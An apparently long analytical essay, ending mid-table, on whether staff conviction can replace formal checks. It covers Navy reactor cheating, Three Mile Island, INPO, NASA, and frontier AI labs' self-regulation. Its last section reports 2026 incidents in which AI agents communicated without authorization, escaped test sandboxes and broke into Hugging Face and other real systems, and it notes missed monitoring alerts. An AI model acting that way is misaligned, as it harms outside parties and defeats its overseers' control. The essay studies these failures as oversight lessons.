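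Investigators established that 32 people aboard the training ship knew of the scheme, and seven of them said they stayed silent because they feared repercussions, according to Brian Bradley's *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (2014). At the briefing, Richardson credited the sailor who came forward with recognizing that cheating was wrong. But according to the investigators, the sailor had hesitated because so many people were involved. He changed his mind when he heard that Air Force missile officers in Montana had been caught cheating on their exams, which made him worry more about being caught himself.

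He may have had both motives. But the sailor had presumably heard about integrity since his first day in the Navy, and the discovery of somebody else's fraud finally moved him to act. Checks therefore seem to have some effect even on people they don't directly examine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that conviction alone keeps a good workforce honest.

### Looking behind the record

An inspector who only checks that forms are complete will approve a forged record. But each of these three frauds left evidence that a suspicious reader could find.

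| Case | How long it lasted | What the record showed | What gave it away, or could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Hampton | At least ten months | Complete water tests | Irregularities that a visiting inspector noticed |
| Charleston | At least seven years | Passing scores | The same five tests, in the same order, since 2004 |
| Bradken | 32 years | Steel that met the standard | Altered test cards |

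Charleston is the most embarrassing case for Naval Reactors because an auditor could have discovered that the exam was insecure without a tip. Comparing the 2005 and 2013 tests would have shown that the site was breaking its own rule about changing questions. The site's resident inspectors did not expose the ring, and neither did the evaluations that headquarters conducts every two years, at least three of which should have taken place while the ring was operating. The Navy's inspector general had also been reviewing the program's examining and training for about four months without exposing the ring when the sailor came forward.

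The executive officer who approved the tests was unaware of the cheating, and a program spokesman said he had held the job for only a small part of that time. Frequent staff changes can weaken a check, since a newcomer may assume that a test his predecessors used for years is sound. But they can also help, and Thomas's altered cards came to light when someone new took over the laboratory. This is why many banks make their traders take two weeks' leave every year, during which a colleague has to handle their accounts.

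The steel case suggests roughly how weak the checks on the foundry's laboratory were. If an outside audit had had a one-in-ten chance each year of noticing the altered cards, Thomas would have had only about a 3 percent chance of lasting 32 years. This probably exaggerates the weakness, because the case is extreme, and other forgers may have been caught in their first year without making the news. Still, an independent laboratory that retested a few castings at random, as the technicians in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution measurements, would have had a much better than one-in-ten chance of catching the fraud each year.

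Someone honest and curious exposed each fraud, but formal rules had put some of those people in a position to find it. The squadron chief was aboard Hampton because the Navy requires outsiders to look at a submarine's records. Without that visit, the falsification might have gone on much longer, since the sailors who knew about it were the ones doing it. The visit exposed the fraud because the chief read the logs carefully, when he could have glanced at a complete set and signed off.

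This also narrows the precondition claim. The Hampton crew's checks on itself were nearly worthless, as the claim predicts, but the squadron's inspection worked because the inspector did not belong to the crew. An organization can therefore still detect a weak unit if the inspectors come from a healthier group.

Detecting the bad welds depended even more on people nearby. A finished weld may look the same whether or not the welder heated the metal properly, so a coworker who watches the job can know something that a later inspector won't. Newport News had a way for workers to report what they saw, and some reported their colleagues. This is the best example here of workers' commitment to safety exposing a problem that didn't show in the paperwork. The reports led to action because the yard had written procedures to compare the welds with and had to tell its customer.

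### Whether the examinations are to blame

Richardson defended the program in 2014 by saying that it looks for problems while they are small and deals with them forcefully. The written exam was only one of three tests for the job. Candidates also faced a three-person oral board and had to show that they could stand the watch, and they would have to requalify on their next ship. After the report, he kept the training reactors shut down, ordered new tests for the people still on watch, and added supervisors to the operating teams.

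These layers are a good reason to think that the reactors were operated safely, but they are weaker evidence about whether the program can detect dishonesty. For instance, if members of the oral boards had used the Pencil Files themselves, the three tests were less independent than they looked. It is fair to claim that discovery shows the system working at Hampton, where a routine inspection found the problem, but at Charleston discovery depended on luck and one nervous sailor.

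Defenders also have more recent evidence. The DoW Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed SUBSAFE maintenance on Virginia-class submarines and described four layers of checking, from the ship's own inspectors up to the Naval Sea Systems Command. The Inspector General concluded that these layers give the Navy reasonable confidence in the work and made no recommendations. Reviewing audits can confirm that they happen, but it reveals little about how many forged records they would catch.

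Critics think the program causes some of the cheating. Christopher Brownfield, a former officer on the submarine USS Hartford, thought his qualification exam demanded far more than the ship's real work did. He wrote that he studied more than 70 hours a week for it and failed. His shipmates then gave him a "study guide" that turned out to be the answer key, and told him none of the other officers had passed legitimately. He refused to use it and took five attempts to pass. He later learned that senior people had falsified his scores to avoid attention from headquarters.

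Brownfield also claimed that most of the fleet did something similar, based on whispered conversations with other instructors at the submarine school, which is weak evidence for such a large claim. USNI Blog's *The Culture Problem Surfaces From the Deep* (2010), which reprinted his account, dismissed his views on strategy as ignorant but took the allegations seriously because they resembled problems a Navy panel had just found in the surface fleet. A submariner who commented on the Hampton case under a pseudonym made a related complaint that the force answers most problems with more rules and data collection, until the weaker people can no longer cope.

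Navy investigators accepted part of this, concluding in their Charleston report that secure exams and personal integrity were not enough and that the Navy also had to reduce the motive to cheat. Richardson had told reporters in February that the need for high scores was not "really a dimension of our program". In the Air Force, by contrast, officials blamed a "culture of fear", according to The Guardian's *US air force officials say 'culture of fear' led to nuclear-force cheating scandal* (2014). By August Richardson had met each of the accused, heard repeatedly about stress at the training site, and begun taking steps to ease it. This is compatible with his February statement, because a sailor can be overworked without needing a score of 90 percent.

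But pressure can't be the whole explanation. Instructors on Charleston's other training ship were presumably under much the same strain, and investigators found no ring there. The difference was the stolen file. The accused gave two reasons, stress and the belief that they would not be caught, and the Navy can fix the second much faster.

Frequent exams may also be easier to cheat on. A busy ship that must examine its operators every month has a strong incentive to reuse old questions. The former engineer officer who blogged about Hampton said it was normally almost impossible to give senior people a requalification exam they hadn't helped prepare or review. At Rickover's Nuclear Power School, by contrast, seven people worked on each test. Fewer exams, written by outsiders and never reused, might measure operators' knowledge better and take less of their time. No published trial has compared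 the two approaches in the nuclear fleet.

Naval Reactors relies on signed records and cannot trust the signatures of people who cheat, so it probably has to expel them. But severe penalties also give bystanders a reason to keep quiet, as seven sailors at Charleston did, and a captain who expects to lose his command over falsified logs may prefer not to look for them. The program also criticizes sites for faults they failed to find themselves, which gives them a reason to look.

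## What happened when NASA and civilian nuclear power copied the Navy

The people involved in the nuclear Navy's frauds had worked under formal checks for most of their careers. The civilian nuclear industry and NASA tried to adopt parts of the Navy's system without that background, and each made its main effort after a disaster. In 2003 Naval Reactors' deputy director, Thomas Beckett, warned a federal safety board that the program's lessons might not carry over to organizations with different missions, cultures, leaders and experience.

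### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically after the pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators, trained to fear overfilling the system, cut the flow. About half the core melted.

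Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there had also cut the emergency flow, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos urging new instructions for every plant with that design, but the crew at Three Mile Island never received new instructions.

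President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission, which reported that October, thought that the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had come to equate obeying the regulations with being safe. It warned that regulations alone could not make a plant safe, and could even do harm once they became so long and complicated that following them took all of people's attention. Above all, it wanted the industry and the regulator to change their attitudes.

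The commission objected to checks that measured the wrong things, but it wanted better checks rather than culture in their place. Its remedies included tougher operator training, systematic study of small failures, and independent evaluations of each plant against standards the industry would set for itself.

### An inspectorate that the industry owns

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, largely to protect themselves. An accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against every other, and utilities had other ways to make electricity. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from a speech in which the head of Detroit Edison told other chief executives that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". INPO's first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of USS Nautilus,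 and he hired many other former officers of the nuclear Navy.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including specialists on loan from other utilities. They watch the staff at work and judge the equipment, procedures and managers. INPO then briefs the company's chief executive in front of the managers. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that INPO had done more than 1,200 of these evaluations by 2010. INPO also reviews training programs and circulates accounts of equipment failures and mistakes. Accounts like these might have warned the crew at Three Mile Island.

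INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year its president showed the grades to all the chief executives in a closed meeting, starting with the best. One executive told Rees that those with the top grade would "puff up", while those at the bottom sat through a frank discussion of their problems. He called it "management by embarrassment". The Navy has no real equivalent, since a captain whose ship fails an examination can lose his command.

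At first INPO sent its evaluation reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and noticed how tactful they were, because chief executives worried about what outsiders might do with a blunt one. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later led INPO, believed this made discussions more candid. As a result, the public can't see what problems INPO found or whether the company fixed them.

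The utilities' mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers its ratings when setting premiums. The prospect of higher premiums may sway executives who don't mind the embarrassment of a poor rating.

Even so, INPO can't close a plant. Its admirers usually cite Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO's criticism through several evaluations. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and met him privately, but a follow-up visit still found many problems. INPO then formed a panel of industry executives, whose harsh findings led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement in 1988. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already ordered the plant shut in March 1987, after learning that operators slept on duty in the control room. Taylor and Wolak present the case as proof that INPO could enforce its recommendations,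 but when the managers left, the company was also losing money every day and needed the regulator's permission to restart.

Rees concluded that INPO's power rested on the regulator's. An executive who ignored INPO knew that federal inspectors might find the same faults and could fine the company or close the plant. Cooperating with INPO was also a way to head off more federal rules. Peer pressure did influence executives, but the threat of regulation gave them a good reason to respond to it.

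### Whether the plants got safer

The capacity factor of American nuclear power plants, which is the electricity they produce as a share of what they would produce at full power all year, rose from less than 50 percent in the early 1970s to almost 91 percent in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became less frequent after Three Mile Island, and the plants that had been most prone to them improved most. The American industry has had no accident like Three Mile Island since.

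That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems. American power reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident and have run for about 4,500 since. If the accident rate had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a 1 in 10 chance of happening that early.

The improvement in day-to-day operation is much too large to be luck, but INPO was only one of several changes. The regulator imposed many new requirements after 1979, and utilities jointly paid for research on better inspection methods. The number of companies operating nuclear plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, so experienced operators ran more of the fleet. Some of the worst plants closed permanently, which raised the average. Utilities also began to earn more by running their reactors well. For instance, California's 1988 agreement with the owner of Diablo Canyon fixed the price of the plant's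 electricity well above its running costs, so every extra hour of operation was profitable.

A 1998 MIT study tried to model INPO's own effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). This makes it plausible that INPO contributed, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Ellis listed the industry's gains in a slide presentation but still called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

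Capacity is also an awkward measure of safety, because a plant can raise it by putting off a shutdown that it needs. Taylor and Wolak note that running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour, while wholesale prices in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. At that price, an owner who sees a worrying instrument reading has a strong reason to put off a shutdown for a week.

### Davis-Besse

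Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had narrowly escaped an accident in 1977, came close to another in 2002. The reactor's coolant contains boric acid, which is harmless to stainless steel but corrodes ordinary steel. Coolant had been leaking for years through a crack in one of the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. In March 2002, workers repairing the tubes found that the acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. At that spot, only the thin stainless steel lining had been holding in water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

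The warnings had been plain. Rust and dried acid had clogged air filters in the reactor building so quickly that workers were changing them every other day or so, and photographs from 2000 showed rust-colored deposits running down the lid. Managers attributed the leaks to other sources and didn't clean the lid well enough to inspect it.

In 2001 other plants found similar cracks, and the regulator wanted vulnerable plants to inspect for them by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse, but the company, FirstEnergy, objected, and the regulator let the plant run until February. The regulator's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced the decision. FirstEnergy had also misled the regulator about how thorough its earlier inspections were, and in 2006 it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

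INPO's evaluators visited the plant while the lid was corroding, and they didn't expose it either. The company's staff, the industry's inspectors and the federal regulator were supposed to be independent, but all three relied heavily on what the plant told them about its own condition, and all three missed or excused the same leak. Naval Reactors uses resident inspectors and demands recorded proof to prevent this.

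Three years earlier, the Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999) had warned that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself and that the regulator lacked the resources or the commitment to do the job. The group was probably too harsh, since plants had improved a great deal by then. But INPO responded to Davis-Besse in 2004 by publishing principles for a strong safety culture, which suggests that 25 years of peer inspection had not created one at every plant.

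### Relying on INPO in 2026

The NRC now relies on INPO more than it used to. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than its own. He has defended plans to inspect plants less often by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. The two bodies also jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the government's account of nuclear safety under an international treaty.

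Nieh's argument is a version of the claim that culture can replace checks, and it has some merit at plants with decades of good performance. But much of what he praises is private formal checking. If Rees was right, INPO's influence will shrink as federal inspectors do less, because companies that ignore INPO will have less to fear.

INPO membership is also voluntary. Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs, but newer companies see less reason to join. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot program for advanced reactors was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers, and another hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the regulator would oversee small reactors. For now, companies with little experience running reactors are the least likely to have INPO's inspectors on site.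 That may change, since INPO has early agreements or contacts with a dozen more firms, and insurers use its practices to decide whom to cover.

### What investigators found at NASA

NASA began comparing itself with the Navy's submarine programs in August 2002. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing 81.7 seconds after launch, according to the Space.com article *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which had 13 members and more than 120 staff, spent nearly seven months on the inquiry, according to its *Executive Summary*.

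The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's organization as much as the foam that hit the shuttle's wing. NASA managers told the board that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem, but investigators found otherwise. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing and couldn't get them. Managers expected them to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which they could hardly do without the pictures. The engineers had estimated the damage with a model designed for much smaller debris, and the piece of foam was about 400 times larger than anything the model could reliably handle. Safety staff attended the meetings but mostly said nothing.

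The Shuttle program had plenty of formal checks. Its list of critical parts included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, but managers had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or about three in four. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. People learn very little about what is dangerous from a rule that managers waive this often.

NASA had already tried to create an independent check. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, investigators recommended a safety office independent of the programs it oversaw. NASA set one up at headquarters, but the safety staff at its space centers still got most of their money from those programs. Congress's auditors criticized this in 1990, and NASA hadn't changed it by 2003. Program managers decided how much safety work to buy, so safety engineers who raised concerns risked upsetting the people who funded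 them. As in Gujarat's factory inspections, the inspectors' financial dependence on those they inspected mattered at least as much as their character.

The board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force before launch. It concluded that engineers who aren't responsible for cost or schedule should own the technical requirements and decide when to waive them. It recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with the sole power to grant waivers.

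The board's one supporting figure was that launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9 percent of the time, while commercial launches failed 14.6 percent of the time. Different rockets and customers could explain much of this gap. The board also had ties to the Navy. Its executive secretary, Theron Bradley, had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1969 to 2002, and at least four others on its support staff were current or former headquarters employees, according to a catalogue entry on a Naval Reactors history site, *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*. Their knowledge must have been useful, but they were unlikely to be the program's toughest critics.

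### Who settles a technical dispute

NASA's own team compared how four programs resolved disagreements between engineers and managers.

| Program | Who decides | Where an objector can appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | The program manager, with advice from the heads of engineering, operations and safety | The head of a space center, or headquarters |
| Naval Reactors | The head of the lead technical section, with the agreement of the other sections involved | The director |
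| New submarines | The program manager and the chief engineer's representative, who must agree | An assistant secretary of the Navy |
| Submarine overhauls | The program manager and two technical representatives, who must agree | The head of the Naval Sea Systems Command |

A submarine program manager may pick the cheapest or quickest option, but only from those the technical authority considers acceptable. A Shuttle manager could also decide which options were acceptable. NASA managers often faced that decision because the agency habitually set goals and then waived them, whereas Navy managers seldom did because their requirements were achievable.

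NASA's team also pointed out that Naval Reactors was organized more like the Shuttle program than like SUBSAFE, because it settled disputes inside its own chain of command. This complicates the board's advice. The two programs had similar structures but very different records, so separating technical authority from management can't fully explain the difference. Naval Reactors could keep both under one director partly because its managers were engineers who had spent their careers on reactors, and partly because its reactors, unlike the Shuttle, are designed to fail slowly.

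The team suggested that NASA might require a project manager, an independent technical authority and an independent safety authority to agree on critical decisions. It recognized that each added veto weakens the project manager's authority, and with it the manager's accountability, until the only person fully responsible is an official several levels up who knows the least about the hardware. That would have worried Rickover, who wanted one person responsible for everything.

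### What NASA adopted

NASA opened an engineering and safety center in 2003 that could run its own tests on any program's problems. In 2005 it made its chief engineer an independent technical authority and gave selected experts around the agency the power to approve or refuse exceptions to technical standards. It soon replaced this arrangement with one based on the engineering and safety chiefs at each space center, whose pay no longer came from the programs. Program managers still ran their projects but needed the chiefs' agreement to accept a serious safety risk.

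The new system was tested in 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded that the shuttle Discovery should not launch because foam could still break off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons, overruled them and explained his decision in public. Neither man tried to block the launch, since the crew could shelter in the space station if the wing was damaged, and Discovery returned safely. Griffin's decision is debatable, but the objections reached the top of the agency before the launch, whereas the worries about Columbia's wing never reached the top at all.

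The Shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing another crew. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two in three chance of completing 22 more safely without any reforms. The clean record is therefore weak evidence that the reforms worked.

Better evidence comes from Boeing's Starliner capsule, which NASA hired the company to build and operate. In June 2024 it carried two astronauts to the space station, and several of its thrusters failed as it approached. Boeing thought the capsule could bring them home. NASA wasn't satisfied that it understood the thrusters, so it sent Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned on another company's spacecraft. This time the managers wanted proof that the flight was safe instead of making the engineers prove it was dangerous.

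The Starliner capsule should probably not have carried a crew. An independent team that NASA appointed in February 2025 found hardware failures, gaps in qualification testing, mistakes by leaders and cultural breakdowns, according to the release published in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) reports that NASA put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, alongside Challenger and Columbia, although nobody was hurt. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, put some of the blame on the agency. "NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space," he said in NASA's account of the findings.

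A week later, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, published its report for 2025. According to NASA's summary, it listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, along with the workforce, budgets and contracts. The panel expected budget cuts to leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. It also worried that buying flights as a service makes it unclear who is accountable for safety. An engineer with the formal power to refuse a waiver can't use it well if a contractor designed the spacecraft and too few people at NASA understand it.

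### What moved and what stayed behind

| Navy practice | Civilian nuclear power | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who don't work for the people they inspect | Yes, from both INPO and the regulator | Partly, after 2003 |
| Sharing small failures across the program | Yes, through INPO | Weakly in 2003, when managers seldom used the database of lessons |
| Engineers who can refuse an exception | Mostly the regulator | Yes, from 2005, though the form soon changed |
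| A route for dissent to the top | Varies by company | Yes |
| One body responsible from design to disposal | No | No |
| A technically trained director with an eight-year term | No | No |

NASA and the civilian nuclear industry copied the Navy practices that managers can create by giving an order, such as inspection teams, reporting systems and rights of appeal. The practices they did not copy take longer to establish or need unusual powers. Naval Reactors recruits most of its engineers straight from college because it finds that habits such as skepticism and frankness are hard to teach later. It also controls its own designs, training and repairs, which no private utility does to the same extent. NASA's administrators change with the president, and its budget changes with Congress.

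Beckett's warning was therefore partly right, but both attempts did some good. INPO seems to have gone further than NASA, and it had advantages that NASA lacked. It began with people who had trained in the Navy's system, its members knew that one badly run plant could ruin them all, and a regulator could close any plant that ignored INPO. NASA was mostly its own regulator, so its technical authority was only as strong as the administrator and the budget allowed.

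## Staff conviction and formal controls at frontier AI companies

Like NASA, frontier AI companies mostly regulate themselves. They employ many people who say openly that they fear the technology. In 2026, several of their models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during testing or training. These incidents are a rough test of how much that fear protects people when formal checks are missing.

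### What staff have said and done

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). One was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By the next day there were more than 1,200, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes their argument that pacing would take cooperation between companies and eventually governments, and that they had to prepare for it in advance.

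In the letter, staff who fear what they are building asked for a mechanism that would bind everyone, including themselves. Rickover similarly wanted someone else to check his work. The letter is some evidence that worried staff do not see their worry as a safeguard.

The letter is weaker evidence of how worried staff are. Employees risk little by signing when the chief executive has signed too, and OpenAI publicly welcomed the idea. The letter also appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company, so some signatories may have been reacting to that news. And because they chose to sign, we can infer little about the colleagues who didn't.

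Some staff have made a larger sacrifice by resigning. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill all humans, as NDTV reported. But a resignation is ambiguous evidence of a strong safety culture. It shows that one person cared a great deal and, at least in Leike's case, that he thought the company cared too little. The company also loses an employee who cared about safety.

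Some employees will publicly oppose their employers' customers. In 2026, nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

Outside ratings are less favorable than the letters. The December 2025 AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that outperforms people. These grades rest largely on what companies publish, so they measure what companies write better than how their staff behave. No frontier company is known to publish an anonymous staff survey about safety. The nuclear plant results suggest that such a survey should ask staff what their colleagues do.

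### Rules the companies wrote for themselves

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards for the most capable models. Top management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group's role is close to that of the safety chief in the Shuttle program, who could only advise. The newsletter AiNews drew attention to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

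The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making sure models behave as intended) and policy. An organization can miss a goal more easily than it can exceed a limit, as NASA's history of waivers shows.

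Nothing suggests that Anthropic's staff became less worried about AI that winter. The company kept its stated concern but removed the one rule that would have stopped it from acting against that concern. Sincere fear of AI can lead people to weaken a check in this way, because they can argue that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind careless ones.

Much of what the companies promised governments concerned released products. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases. The worst incident of the year, however, happened during internal testing. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls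 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

In September OpenAI proposed a much stricter control in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

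The details resemble concurrence at Naval Reactors. Several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, management could overrule the safety group. The managers with vetoes would still all work for the same chief executive, however. Managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. OpenAI also recommended tamper-proof records of what models do, which would help the way signed test records help a submarine auditor.

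By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a board committee oversees them. The company also reported holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

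### Checks from outside

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match him. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study how AI models behave.

The terms are narrower than Altman's pledge because the assessors get access based on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers this a retreat from the pledge but praises the choice of assessors. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally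 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

That last condition is useful because it makes a refusal public. But Navy shipyards have permanent resident inspectors who can stop work. A visiting team with a four-month contract may hesitate to offend a host that might not invite it back.

Outside assessors also rarely set their own terms. In January 2026, six months before the worst incident became public, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warned in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. They proposed four levels of assurance. At the first, which they considered the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows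 how to do this. The paper also recommended that audits cover models that companies use only internally.

Government requirements are recent. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report certain serious incidents to the state. A loss of control over a model has to be reported only if it kills or injures someone, so the law may not have required reports of that year's incidents. Illinois has passed an audit law. How much it helps will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditors, which made a difference in the experiment with factories in Gujarat.

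The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is unusual in addressing culture directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to promote a healthy risk culture, signs of which include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns. The code also divides responsibility for risk among managers, people who support and monitor them, and people who provide assurance, much like the three lines model. It therefore requires signatories to demonstrate their culture, which adds a formal check instead of replacing one.

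Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29 that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Earlier that month, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do and promised to support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

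### The incidents of 2026

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents (models working through tasks on their own) were communicating without authorization and reaching the internet from environments that should have blocked access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who later handled the problem didn't know how much the team had seen. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, the security team opened an incident, repaired the faults it knew about, and let cybersecurity tests resume. On July 11, agents in those tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

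Staff could also have stopped the evaluation on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity, but the people on call decided that it could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI began investigating an alert of its own. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and disclosed it the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them.

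OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors with the benefit of hindsight. Escalation also failed. As at Three Mile Island, the warning existed but didn't reach the people who needed it.

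OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to analyze the event, but only for July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the May observations, the June alert and the discovery on July 19. The two groups could study how the agents behaved, but the public's information about how OpenAI handled the warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

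Anthropic started reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On July 30 it reported three cases in which its Claude models had gotten into real systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the test environments and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to Amodei that the earliest case dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. He complained that Anthropic hadn't said whether anyone had noticed unusual activity earlier, or who was responsible for reviewing the network records.

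The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic's staff found in August while assembling files for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July account, which had described the cases as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, and admitted that it had relied too much on the models' own explanations.

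Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some risky tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which it had deliberately given a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorized actions. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

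| Incident | Missing or faulty control | Who recognized it | Time unrecognized | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
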